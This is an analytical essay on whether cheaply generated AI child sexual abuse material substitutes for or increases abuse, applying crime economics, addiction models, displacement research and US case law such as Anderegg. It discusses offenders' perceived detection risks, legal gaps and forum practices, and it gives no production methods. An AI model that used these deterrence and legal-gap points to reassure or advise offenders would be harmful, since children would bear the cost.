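# Does cheap AI-generated child abuse material reduce or increase offending?

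## What generative AI made cheaper, and the dispute about its effect

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. For most of its history, making a new realistic image required photographing or filming a real child. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text from patterns in existing examples, has removed that requirement. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, date the change to 2021 and 2022, when capable image generators became openly available; reports of abuse images made with them followed in 2023. The effect on children is disputed. Some offenders might use synthetic images instead of harming real children, or the images might encourage further abuse and attract people who would never have offended before.

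AI CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. It may be wholly synthetic, showing a child who does not exist, or it may start from a real child's image, whether an ordinary photograph or a record of earlier abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that a widely used collection of training images contained links to CSAM, so even a wholly synthetic image may derive in part from real victims. A contact offence is a sexual offence against a child, committed in person. It is distinct from image offences and from online solicitation, in which someone approaches a child over the internet for sexual purposes.

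### The full cost of an abuse image

The obstacles to producing an abuse image are the need for money, skill, time and access to a child, the risk of punishment, and moral discomfort. These have not all changed in the same way since 2022.

The biggest change is that offenders no longer need access to a child, because they can generate a wholly synthetic image or alter an existing picture. *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, describes offenders quickly producing imagery that once required real victims, extensive expertise or a long course of offending. Making the material also takes less skill and time. Protect Children, a Finnish child-protection organisation, anonymously surveyed people searching for CSAM for its *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026). Respondents who had made AI CSAM generally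 said that it took little or no technical knowledge. Their answers probably make the task look somewhat easier than it is, because they exclude people who tried and gave up.

The financial savings from generative AI are easy to overstate. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Pay, click, abuse*, offenders can pay less than the price of a family takeaway meal to watch and direct the live abuse of a child in another country. Price was hardly an obstacle for those buyers before generative AI, so a free synthetic image saves them little.

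The risk component is what economists call expected punishment, the probability of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the penalty. Severity has not fallen in Britain, where making, possessing and sharing AI CSAM were already crimes and a bill before Parliament in early 2026 added an offence covering the tools used to generate it. The law on wholly synthetic images varies elsewhere. The probability of getting caught is harder to judge. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue, plausibly, that private production is harder to detect, but they don't estimate how much harder. Offenders also act on what they believe the law is. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, in which 40% of UK adults either thought AI CSAM was legal or were unsure.

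Moral discomfort deters some offenders. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research looks at what shapes the behaviour of child sex offenders* summarises a study of a darknet forum for undetected offenders. Its users said that guilt, shame and awareness of the harm to children helped hold them back, as did fear of discovery by the police or by family and friends. A belief that synthetic images hurt nobody would weaken the guilt but not the fear of discovery. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Growing demand for AI-generated abuse revealed*, a law firm's account of research at Anglia Ruskin University, describes forum users who wrongly regard the material as victimless. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think this belief lowers inhibitions, but concede that there is little evidence directly linking such beliefs to the risk of offending.

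Access to real CSAM has also changed. *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026), published by the British online safety regulator Ofcom, reports the impressions of respondents to the Protect Children survey, which Ofcom commissioned. Of those respondents, 33% thought CSAM had become harder to access, 23% thought it had become easier and 44% saw no change. For the first group, real CSAM has become harder to get while synthetic images have become easier to get.

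None of this makes a contact offence much easier to commit. The psychologist Michael Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model, which Ó Ciardha and colleagues apply to AI CSAM, separates the motives for sexual offending, such as a sexual interest in children, from the conditions that let someone act on them: poor self-control, alcohol, access to a victim and lack of supervision. Generative AI has changed the conditions for image offences, but a contact offence still requires access to a child. If generative AI affects contact offending, it would therefore have to do so mostly by changing offenders' desires, beliefs or use of time.

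### Rival predictions

The hopeful prediction, known as substitution, is that people will use synthetic material instead of real CSAM or instead of committing a contact offence, so that both decline. In 2018 the philosophers Moen and Sterri explored a version of this argument, considering child-like sex robots, fiction and computer-generated images. They suggested that where no real child is involved, making and using such material may not be harmful in itself, and that for some people it could be an outlet that prevents an offence. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who set out the argument to respond to it, found few unequivocal advocates of it in peer-reviewed work.

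Ó Ciardha and colleagues first dispute the premise that no real child is involved. AI CSAM implicates real children through the abuse images in some training data and through fabricated pictures of identifiable minors. They add that users may build up a tolerance and go on to more extreme or real material, and that adolescents now use the tools to target classmates. They also reject a comparison with drug treatment, because a clinic provides a controlled substance in measured, supervised doses, whereas people use AI CSAM privately, without limit, and often in contact with others who approve. Current generators can also produce more extreme material than the earlier philosophers had envisaged. Even so, Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave room for research into some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI CSAM and not built from images of real children, that might help particular individuals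 to live without offending. Their reply is persuasive against the idea of AI CSAM as therapy, but it does not settle whether substitution happens. An image can wrong the child it depicts and still take the place of another offence, and people often substitute one thing for another without clinical supervision.

Much of the dispute over substitution is about catharsis, the claim that viewing material discharges a sexual urge and so makes acting on it less likely. But substitution can occur without catharsis. Suppose a man spends ten hours a week looking for real CSAM, then begins to spend six of those hours generating synthetic images. His use of real CSAM has fallen, though his sexual interest in children may be as strong as before or stronger. Similarly, a buyer with a fixed sum might spend some of it on synthetic images instead, and someone else might choose them because he thinks the penalty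 is lighter. An experiment that refuted catharsis would not rule out any of these cases. They are less reassuring than catharsis would be, however, because the effect lasts only as long as the new habit takes up the time. Substitution is also more likely to reduce hours of searching than the abuse of a child in the offender's own home, which may take little time and no money.

Two things are complements, rather than substitutes, when making one cheaper raises demand for the other. Escalation, in which a person moves from less to more serious material or offences, perhaps because familiar images lose their effect, would make AI CSAM a complement to real abuse. *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, a set of slides by Soloveva, one of the researchers on the Protect Children survey, reports that some respondents called AI CSAM a gateway. These remarks are useful, but they are opinions about a risk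 and do not record what anyone went on to do.

Normalisation changes beliefs by making abuse seem more acceptable, through repeated exposure or the approval of other users. This can happen even if the material a person views never becomes more severe. It can also spread through a group, changing the attitudes of people who generate no material themselves.

Entry, by contrast, concerns people who would not have offended when making this material was harder. Ó Ciardha and colleagues have in mind adults who are sexually interested in children but had not offended because of conscience or fear of the law. Others may have no such interest. Interviews in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a study of fabricated sexual images in general, pointed to money, curiosity, a wish to cause harm and encouragement from peers as motives. Any of these could lead someone to make an image of a child once it takes little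 enough effort.

All of these predictions can hold for different people, and the balance depends heavily on how many people each applies to. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 existing users of real CSAM give it up for synthetic images, while 0.2% of 100,000 people who had never offended start making AI CSAM. That adds 200 offenders, so the number of people committing image offences rises even though existing users were more likely to switch than non-offenders were to start.

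### Four outcomes that the dispute mixes together

Whether that hypothetical result is better or worse for children depends on which outcomes one counts. There are at least four: contact offences, demand for real CSAM, online solicitation, and the making of images of real children. Some could rise while others fall, and arguments about AI CSAM often shift from one outcome to another.

The Internet Watch Foundation, for instance, states that AI CSAM increases the risk of contact offending, and cites a 2021 Protect Children survey as illustrating a potential progression from viewing CSAM to contact offending. But the survey questions covered thinking about or seeking direct contact with children after viewing CSAM, which includes approaches that never led to a contact offence. The survey also predates the first reports of AI CSAM. The foundation's claim that no evidence supports AI CSAM as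 an effective form of harm reduction is better supported, but that lack of evidence does not show that AI CSAM increases offending.

Generative AI could also cause harm without changing anyone's sexual psychology. Offenders can use fabricated images to threaten children into sending real ones, which could increase online solicitation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that police who must work out whether a realistic picture shows an actual child have less time for children in immediate danger. Contact abuse could therefore last longer. The five predictions include neither effect, and either could occur even if substitution were common.

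Images of real children cause harm regardless of the other three outcomes. The Internet Watch Foundation has followed the case of a survivor it calls Olivia, whose abuser exploited her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have adapted generative models to images of her abuse. Another survivor, using the name Megan, told *The Guardian* in 2024 that she feared altered pictures could make it seem that she had not been harmed. Ordinary CSAM has long caused survivors distress. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70% of survivors whose abuse had been recorded constantly feared being recognized by someone who had seen the images, and 30% said this had already happened. New images add to the number that a stranger might have seen.

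Children with no history of abuse are also at risk. In *Where's the harm?*, a webinar from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, the Internet Watch Foundation analyst Mariya Kraft described how offenders targeted a British secondary school in late 2025. They took pupils' pictures from the school's website and social networks, turned them into sexual images and demanded payment from the school. The foundation assessed 150 of the images as illegal. It also cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL across 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

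How much AI CSAM depicts real children is uncertain. Kraft told the webinar that the vast majority of what analysts see draws on recognisable children, mostly known victims. That share may be too high, because analysts can sometimes tell that an image is synthetic only by recognising the victim and knowing that the scene never happened. They could mistake a convincing image of an invented child for a photograph. Soloveva reports that among survey respondents who viewed AI CSAM, 77% viewed wholly synthetic material, 64% viewed altered images of real children and 64% viewed material derived from existing CSAM. These categories overlap, and about three in five respondents doubted that they could tell AI imagery from photographs. Even so, most reported viewing some material that involved real children.

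### The missing studies

Direct research on offenders' use of AI began late. Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, reviewed the field for the Australian Institute of Criminology. Their first research question was how offenders use AI. They searched 13 databases and websites for work in English from January 2010 to March 2024, and kept 33 empirical studies from 985 records. All 33 dealt with prevention, detection or investigation, such as software that sorts seized files or flags suspicious conversations, and none examined the use of AI to offend. One study did analyse the behaviour of CSAM creators on the dark web, but the AI in it was a tool the researchers used, not one the offenders used.

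Wolbers and colleagues called this the main gap in the research, and thought too little time had passed since the first reports in 2023 for empirical work to appear. They used a rapid review method, screening only the first several hundred results when a database returned many more, and excluding reviews and conceptual papers. They may have missed a study or two, but are unlikely to have missed a large body of research.

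Studies have appeared since. The Protect Children survey, which ran from June 2025 to January 2026, offered people searching for CSAM on the dark web a questionnaire and sources of help in place of results. Around 300,000 people opened it, nearly 50,000 began answering and 20,592 made up the final sample. Of these, 29% had viewed AI CSAM and 10% had created it. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 about making, sharing and receiving sexualised AI images, with and without consent.

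This work has begun to show who uses the tools, but their effect on offending is harder to determine. The Protect Children survey reached people while they were looking for CSAM, so it would have missed those in whom substitution had gone furthest, who had stopped searching and switched entirely to generating images at home. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show what the 29% would have done if AI CSAM had not existed.

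A cleaner test is difficult to imagine. Researchers cannot lawfully or ethically give AI CSAM to some volunteers and not others. The tools also spread across much of the world within a few years, leaving few unaffected places to compare. Crime records lag behind events because many victims of contact abuse tell nobody until long afterwards.

Both sides therefore rely on evidence that predates generative AI. Those open to the idea that such material can substitute for offending can point to population studies such as Diamond and colleagues (2011), which associated wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending. Their opponents cite Insoll and colleagues (2022), who found that CSAM users who viewed it more often and viewed more extreme material were more likely to seek contact with children. Applying the first finding to AI CSAM requires assuming that synthetic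 abuse images affect potential offenders much as a general supply of pornography did. For the second, one has to assume that heavy use helped cause users to seek contact, and was not simply a sign that they were already more inclined to do so.

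## How the economics of crime models a fall in cost

Economists have a standard method for working out how one activity changes when a related one becomes cheaper, and they have applied it to crime since the late 1960s. The method cannot replace the missing data on AI CSAM, but it does identify the quantities that determine whether contact offending rises or falls.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, proposes that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this account offenders need not have different motives from other people, only different benefits and costs. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

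EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment, Y is what the offender gains, including psychological satisfaction, and U converts gains into satisfaction. The first term covers the case in which a court convicts him and the second the case in which he gets away with it. If satisfaction rises in simple proportion to the gain, the expression reduces to Y − pf, the gain less the expected punishment. Time, skill and moral discomfort also count against the gain, and adding them and any money spent to the expected punishment gives the full cost.

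Suppose a man would get a benefit of 10, in arbitrary units, from making an abuse image. Time and skill would cost him 4 and moral discomfort 3. He thinks he has a 1% chance of a punishment that would cost him 500, which adds 5. The full cost of 12 exceeds the benefit, so he does not offend. If new software cuts the cost of time and skill to 1, the full cost falls to 9 and he does offend, although neither his desires nor the law has changed.

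The two parts of expected punishment, the probability of conviction and the severity of the sentence, may not matter equally. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, from larceny to homicide, in which offending usually responded more to the probability than to the severity. He infers that offenders, on balance, like risk. Image offences were not among the seven, but if the pattern applies to them, keeping sentences for AI CSAM high would only partly make up for offenders' belief that they won't be caught.

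### Effects on contact offending

A lower full cost should increase the use of synthetic material itself. Existing users will use more of it, and people for whom the old cost slightly outweighed the benefit will start. This part of the prediction is about as reliable as any in economics.

The effect on contact offending is harder to predict. Economists call it a cross-price effect, the change in the quantity of one thing when the price of another changes, and usually express it as an elasticity. If the elasticity of contact offending with respect to the full cost of synthetic material is 0.1, a 10% fall in that cost reduces contact offending by 1%, and the two are substitutes. At −0.1, the same fall increases contact offending by 1%, and they are complements. The definition also applies to real CSAM, although the market for images adds complications.

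Becker includes the punishments for "competing offenses" among the influences on a person's offending, and he cites evidence that offenders switch between crimes. The word "competing" implies that the offences are substitutes, but his model doesn't require any two offences to be substitutes.

Image use and contact offending can both increase, because a person can take the time for them from work, sleep or television. Whether they do depends on how using the images changes the value a person places on a contact offence. Catharsis would lower that value and escalation would raise it. The theory of choice is consistent with both, so an economist has to take one assumption or the other from psychology.

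When material takes less time or money to obtain, users also have more of both for other things. Someone who once needed eight hours to find what he wanted and now needs two could spend the other six on more images, on approaching children online or on something harmless, and the model does not determine which.

Two further effects would look like complementarity in crime figures but are not strictly cross-price effects, because they weaken the deterrents to contact offences directly. Normalisation reduces the moral discomfort of committing a contact offence, and strain on police detection reduces the chance of being punished for one.

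### Existing offenders and entrants

In Becker's model, total offending is the sum of each person's offences. The effect on both contact and image offences therefore depends on how many existing and new users there are and on how each group responds.

In an invented population of 10,000 existing users, 2%, or 200 people, commit a contact offence in a given year. Cheap synthetic material cuts that number by a quarter, to 150. It also draws in 20,000 new users. Without the material, 0.1% of them, or 20 people, would have committed a contact offence each year. With it, 0.4%, or 80 people, do. There are 50 fewer offenders among existing users but 60 more among new users, so the total rises by 10 a year despite the material's large protective effect on the higher-risk group.

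The break-even point is an increase of 0.25 percentage points in the entrants' rate of offending, from 0.1% to 0.35%. Across 20,000 entrants, that adds 50 offenders, which cancels the fall of 50 among existing users. With a smaller increase the total falls, and with a larger one it rises. In general, the break-even increase equals the number of existing users, times their rate of contact offending, times the proportional cut in that rate, divided by the number of entrants. Modest changes to any of these can change whether the total rises or falls.

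| Change to the example | Existing users | Entrants | Net change in offenders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50 | +60 | +10 |
| Existing users' offending falls by a tenth, not a quarter | −20 | +60 | +40 |
| 4% of existing users would otherwise offend each year, not 2% | −100 | +60 | −40 |
| 10,000 people enter, not 20,000 | −50 | +30 | −20 |
| 100,000 people enter, and their rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | −50 | +100 | +50 |

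If there are many entrants, even a small harmful effect on them could outweigh a substantial benefit among existing users, and researchers could fail to detect it. With 100,000 entrants, the break-even increase is only 0.05 percentage points. A researcher who followed 1,000 of them for a year would expect to see half an extra offender on average, which a study of that size could not distinguish from chance.

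Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and attribute too much offending to the images. Suppose they found that 0.4% of entrants committed contact offences, against 0.05% of the general public. It would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the images, because people who choose to make AI CSAM were probably more likely to offend anyway. The relevant comparison is with the 0.1% of entrants who, in the example, would have committed contact offences without AI CSAM.

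Counting offenders also leaves out how many children each one abuses. In the original example, suppose each of the 50 existing users who stopped would have abused two children, and each of the 60 new offenders abuses one. The number of offenders rises by 10, but the number of children abused falls by 40.

### Violent films and time use

Substitution through time use is well documented in research on violent films. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) asked whether assaults in the United States rose or fell on days when many people went to see violent films. The national audience for these films varies widely from one weekend to the next, because popular films differ considerably in how violent they are and sell most of their tickets soon after release. The researchers compared this variation with daily police records of assault and intimidation from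 1995 to 2004.

Bad weather could fill cinemas and empty the streets, making films seem to reduce crime when they did not. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore adjusted for weather, season, holidays and large television audiences. They also predicted each day's cinema audience from the same films' audience the following weekend. They based their main estimates on this prediction because local conditions on the day could hardly affect it.

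For every million people who watched a strongly violent film, violent crime fell by 1.3% between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by 1.9% between midnight and 6 a.m. For mildly violent films, the reductions were 1.1% and 2.1%. Non-violent films had no statistically significant effect. The researchers estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend. They found no rebound on the following Monday and Tuesday, or up to three weeks later, so the films had not merely postponed the violence.

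Dahl and DellaVigna attribute the evening reduction to "voluntary incapacitation". Violent films attract young men, who commit a disproportionate share of assaults, and keep them away from places such as bars where they might fight. The audience has left by midnight, so the reduction after midnight needs another explanation. Much of it probably came from moviegoers drinking less, because American cinemas rarely served alcohol. The reductions were on average one and a half times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults. They were also two to three times as large among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could legally drink, as among those aged 17 to 20.

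The researchers found no sign of catharsis, and it isn't needed to explain the reduction in violence. After allowing for the kind of people each film attracted, they found that strongly violent films led to somewhat more violence than milder ones, as laboratory experiments on arousal would predict. This estimated increase was only marginally significant and about a third of the size of the reduction from keeping people away from more dangerous activities. The films may therefore have made viewers slightly more aggressive while reducing violence overall that night.

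In the film study's model, the net effect of a film is the violence that follows from watching it minus the violence that would have followed from whatever the viewer gave up. The second quantity is what makes the model hard to apply to AI CSAM. A cinema keeps people out of bars for an evening, but synthetic images mostly replace other time at a screen, and the user may be drinking while viewing them. The study is good evidence that harmful material can reduce harm by occupying people's time, but the conditions that produced this effect are mostly absent for AI CSAM.

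Even for films, the average effect may hide considerable variation. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, a later study of separate local markets, found that violent films reduced violent crime in some, increased it in others and made no measurable difference in the rest.

### Habits that build up

Three weeks is a short time to judge a habit, and Dahl and DellaVigna say their design cannot measure long-run effects. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) model goods whose effects accumulate. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on past use as well as present use. Past use forms a stock that grows with each episode and gradually fades. A good is potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads him to use more later. This requires heavier past use to make present use more attractive, by enough to outweigh his growing concern about the consequences.

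In their model, a permanent fall in price may have only a small effect on use at first, but the effect grows as the stock of past use builds up. Early figures on cheap synthetic material would therefore understate the eventual increase in its use. There can also be a threshold of past use, where people below it drift back to abstinence and people above it settle into regular use. A fall in price lowers the threshold, so some people who would have tried the material once or twice and stopped now carry on.

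The third result is that a temporary shock can have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy give the examples of a teenager who starts using a drug under peer pressure and a soldier who starts under the stress of war. By the time the pressure ends, each has used enough to remain addicted. A period of very easy access could presumably have the same effect. If so, making the tools harder to get afterwards would prevent new people from starting, but would not return everyone to their earlier behaviour.

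Becker and Murphy's model describes how a person consumes one good over time. Extending it to contact offending requires the further assumption that accumulated use of synthetic images makes a contact offence more attractive. If that is true, the images can be a substitute for contact offending in the short run and a complement to it in the long run.

Suppose that a year of use prevents 3 units of risk in that year by taking up time, and adds 1 unit of lasting risk by strengthening desire or weakening inhibition. A fifth of the accumulated risk fades each year. The accumulated risk is 1 in the first year, 1.8 in the second, 2.44 in the third and 2.95 in the fourth, still less than the 3 units prevented. In the fifth year it reaches 3.36, and use becomes harmful on balance. It eventually approaches 5, which leaves a lasting net increase of 2. A careful study that followed users for the first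 three years would correctly find that the material was reducing risk. If half the accumulated risk faded each year, the total would never exceed 2 and the protective effect would last.

This example depends on the lasting risk being real, which is what those who expect catharsis and those who expect escalation disagree about. The addiction model has also had a mixed reception. *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, a study of American cigarette taxes, found that earlier evidence for the model's central prediction, that people adjust their present use to expected future prices, was very fragile. With a new test, however, it found strong evidence that smoking fell after states announced a tax increase but before they imposed it. This dispute matters less for AI CSAM because the reversal in the example doesn't require foresight, only that past use makes present use more attractive. Becker and Murphy point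 out that under this condition, even people who ignore the future entirely can become addicted.

### Effort, risk and excuses

Criminologists make an argument similar to the economists'. Situational crime prevention, an approach associated with the British criminologist Ronald Clarke, aims to make particular crimes harder, riskier and more difficult to excuse, whatever the character of potential offenders. Generative AI has done roughly the reverse for image offences, including by giving offenders the excuse that no child was involved.

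Critics of situational prevention have long objected that offenders who find one crime blocked will do something else. Criminologists call this displacement, and their research on it is the largest body of evidence on whether crimes substitute for one another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American research centre, lists five forms. Offenders may change the time, place, target or method, or switch to a different kind of offence, which is the form that matters for AI CSAM.

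Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention projects and concluded that displacement was the exception. Where it did occur, it was on average smaller than the project's reduction in crime. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary of the review, evaluators found displacement in 26% of the instances in which they looked for it, and the figure for switching to another offence was also 26%. In 27% of instances they found a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also fell beyond the project's target.

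If offenders seldom take up a second crime when the first becomes harder, the two are weak substitutes, and making the first easier should not greatly reduce the second. This counts against both the hope that cheap synthetic images will prevent many contact offences and the fear that suppressing AI CSAM would drive its users to abuse children. If the two crimes were complements, we would expect diffusion of benefits, which occurred about as often as displacement.

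This inference is only loosely supported. The review covered crime prevention in general, and sexual interest in children may link image offences to contact offences more closely than most crimes are linked to each other. The evaluations also measured what happened when a crime became harder. If habits build up as Becker and Murphy describe, making a crime easier by the same amount may not have an equal and opposite effect. Displacement research also provides little evidence about whether new people start offending. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing uses "displacement" only for offenders who change what they do, and classes the arrival of new offenders separately, as "replacement".

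### Perceived lawlessness

Steel, Newman and colleagues (2022) adapt these ideas to CSAM in *Lawless space theory for online child sexual exploitation material offending*. A lawless space is an online environment in which users believe that nobody capable of stopping them is watching. They propose that offenders choose the space that meets their needs with the least friction. Friction here means the money an offence takes, the time spent searching and learning, and psychological strain such as anxiety about detection or conflict between a person's conduct and his view of himself. Friction is therefore close to full cost, except that it includes perceived risk instead of actual risk.

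Steel and colleagues argue that each visit without consequences makes the next feel safer, even when the chance of arrest is unchanged, and that contact with other users has a similar effect. The p in Becker's formula, taken as perceived risk, would therefore fall with experience. A warning should work best on someone's first attempt, before perceived risk has begun to fall.

They also distinguish the decision to become involved in a type of crime, which takes planning and learning, from the decision to commit it on a particular occasion, which is quick once everything is in place. For AI CSAM, making it easier or cheaper to become involved mainly affects whether people start, while making each occasion easier or cheaper mainly affects how much existing users do.

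Steel and colleagues expect long-standing offenders to stay with older technologies, because people tend to stay with what they know, and newcomers to use ones they already know from lawful activities. If this holds for generative AI, which hundreds of millions of people now use for ordinary purposes, existing users of real CSAM would be slow to switch and entrants quick to start. In the worked example, the use of real CSAM would then fall less among the 10,000 existing users, and there would be more than 20,000 entrants. Ó Ciardha and colleagues, who apply the theory to AI CSAM, regard the new tools as an unprecedented expansion of lawless space.

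Lawless space theory is still mostly a proposal. Steel and colleagues base it on existing research and outline how others might test it, starting with a questionnaire on whether people see the internet as lawless. They acknowledge that nobody has tracked individual offenders' choice of technology over time, which would be necessary to test the prediction about newcomers.

### Whether compulsive offenders respond to cost

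Many people may object that this model misdescribes sexual offending, because someone with a compulsive attraction to children does not weigh probabilities against penalties. Some evidence supports them. Steel and colleagues cite research likening heavy pornography use to substance addiction, and experiments in which sexual arousal weakened people's inhibitions. They also report that only about a fifth of CSAM offenders in studies from the 2000s had taken sophisticated steps to hide their collections, even though such steps took little money or effort and the penalties were severe. Offenders who carefully weighed the risks would have done more, although the most careful may never have come to researchers' attention.

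Becker expressly says that his model does not assume "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". It requires only that some people offend less when offending is harder or feels more dangerous, and addicts often respond this way. Becker and Murphy cite research finding that even small changes in American liquor taxes had a large effect on deaths from cirrhosis, a disease of heavy drinkers. They note that either heavy drinkers cut down or fewer people became heavy drinkers.

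The evidence on CSAM is more limited but points the same way. In 2013 some search engines began to warn people who looked for it. Searches for CSAM then fell on the engines with warnings but not on the others, although Steel and colleagues caution that this does not prove the warnings were the cause. The darknet forum users studied in Australia also said that fear of discovery helped hold them back. Opportunity and risk seem to influence the behaviour of at least some people with a strong sexual interest in children.

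Changes in cost probably affect the most compulsive people least. This weakens the prediction that cheap synthetic material will reduce contact offending, because that prediction relies on substitution by existing users, the group in which compulsion is likely to be most common. Entrants, by definition, are people whose behaviour changed because the cost fell. If existing users' contact offending did not respond to the cost of synthetic material at all, the reduction of 50 offenders in the worked example would disappear and the 60 additional offenders would remain.

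## Whether synthetic images displace images of real abuse

Cheap synthetic images could protect children even if they changed no one's desires. Some people abuse children to sell the recordings, and they would have less reason to do so if their customers switched to synthetic images. American judges have reasoned about the CSAM market this way since 1982, first to justify banning the sale of real images and later to question a ban on synthetic ones.

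### The market in American law

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against distributing sexual images of children under 16, even images that were not obscene. Obscene is the legal term for sexual material so offensive and so lacking in serious value that the First Amendment does not protect it as free speech. The Court reasoned in part that producers can work in secret but need a visible distribution network to sell, so the most practical way to stop them may be to "dry up the market" by punishing sellers severely. It added that sales give producers an economic motive. In economic terms, punishing sellers makes distribution more expensive and leaves less money for producers, who then abuse fewer children.

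The Court extended this reasoning to buyers in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), which a later appeals opinion, Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), recounts. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court had held that a state could not punish someone merely for keeping obscene films at home. Ohio nevertheless convicted a man for four photographs of adolescents that police found in his house. The Court allowed Ohio to punish possession because the state hoped "to destroy a market for the exploitative use of children", not to protect the man's mind, and could reasonably expect the punishment to reduce demand and therefore production.

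Both arguments assume that production depends on how much money the images make. The Court did not test that assumption, and did not need to, because it also relied on a harm that occurs whether or not producers respond to demand. Images of real abuse are a permanent record of it, and their circulation adds to the child's suffering.

In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The government had argued that it could not eliminate the market for real CSAM without also banning virtual images. The Court found this implausible because, if the two were interchangeable, real images would be "driven from the market by the indistinguishable substitutes". It reasoned that few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if they could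 use computer images instead.

This argument relies on the same reasoning as *Ferber*, that producers who earn less will abuse fewer children, but here competition rather than punishment reduces their earnings. The Court's statement was conditional, though, and the Court made it to rebut the government's argument, not to report a finding about how producers behave. The decision rested mainly on two other points: no child took part in making the images, and the government had shown only "a remote connection" between them and later abuse.

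The evidence before the Court was poor. In *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography* (2007), Malamuth and Huppin note that Congress had relied mostly on testimony from clinicians and government agents about their own experience, not on published research. They knew of no studies of virtual images either, so they assumed that findings about real CSAM would also apply to virtual images that viewers could not tell apart from it. That assumption is reasonable for the effect on viewers, but it does not help predict the effect on producers, because two images can affect viewers identically even if a child was abused to make only one of them.

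### *Anderegg* and the present law

After its 2002 defeat, Congress passed a narrower law, the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene images of minors even if the minor does not exist. Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, faces four charges under it. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images and of sending such material to a child under 16. They concede that the images do not depict a real child.

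On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld a trial judge's dismissal of the possession charge. The other three charges remain. The judges held that *Stanley* protects possession at home and that the Supreme Court had already rejected every reason the government gave for an exception, including the claim that a ban would shrink the commercial market for real CSAM. The Supreme Court's conditional remark about markets, made when AI image generation barely existed, therefore helped decide the case. The judges also noted that the government had repeated its 2002 arguments linking virtual images to abuse without adding support.

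The ruling reduces expected punishment less than it might seem to. Someone who generates obscene images at home has also produced them, and Anderegg still faces a production charge. The ruling also does not protect people who obtain such images from others. In 2025 another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected a challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the children are real or fictional (*United States v. Eddie Seaton*, Counsel Stack). A separate federal ban, which the Supreme Court left in place in 2002 without ruling on it, covers pictures of real children altered to look sexual. Wholly synthetic images that are not obscene remain protected under *Ashcroft*. The British ban, by contrast, applies whether or not an image looks real.

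Two of the three judges in *Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for further guidance. In a concurring opinion reproduced by Law.co, they noted that the market for synthetic images might affect demand for real ones as training material, because some training data contains CSAM. This possibility did not arise in 2002. The child-protection group PACT also urges the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision in a response to the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). Calvert (2026) similarly called for clarification in November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

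Economists would call the judges' concern derived demand, as when demand for bread creates demand for flour. But developers can train any number of models on the same image, whereas baking uses up flour, so old recordings could supply most of this demand without any new abuse. The argument is stronger when applied to existing victims, whose images gain a new use and circulate further.

### What buyers want

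Synthetic images can displace real ones only if buyers are willing to accept them instead. Most respondents to the Protect Children survey doubted that they could tell the two apart, but they may still care which one they have. Some offenders may want to know that the abuse took place, while others may prefer to believe that no child was involved. Displacement depends on the relative size of these groups, which is unknown.

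Offenders' use of the tools suggests that many care whether an image depicts a real child. In December 2025 analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation examined a dark web forum offering 202 custom models, some built to reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and other identifiable children. In an earlier case, one offender shared models of 128 victims. People who seek out models of real children want images of a particular child, so an image of an invented child, however realistic, would not satisfy them.

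The foundation placed 65% of the AI-generated abuse videos it assessed in 2025 in the most serious British legal category, compared with 43% of other illegal videos. Part of the gap may come from where analysts find each kind. If the gap also reflects what users want, some users are generating material that was previously scarce, so at least part of their use adds to the consumption of real CSAM instead of replacing it.

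### Producers who are not paid

A fall in price affects only producers who abuse children for money. Many others record abuse they would have committed anyway, or make images to keep, to trade or to impress other offenders. Much new material also comes from children tricked or pressured by offenders into filming themselves, which costs the offender almost nothing.

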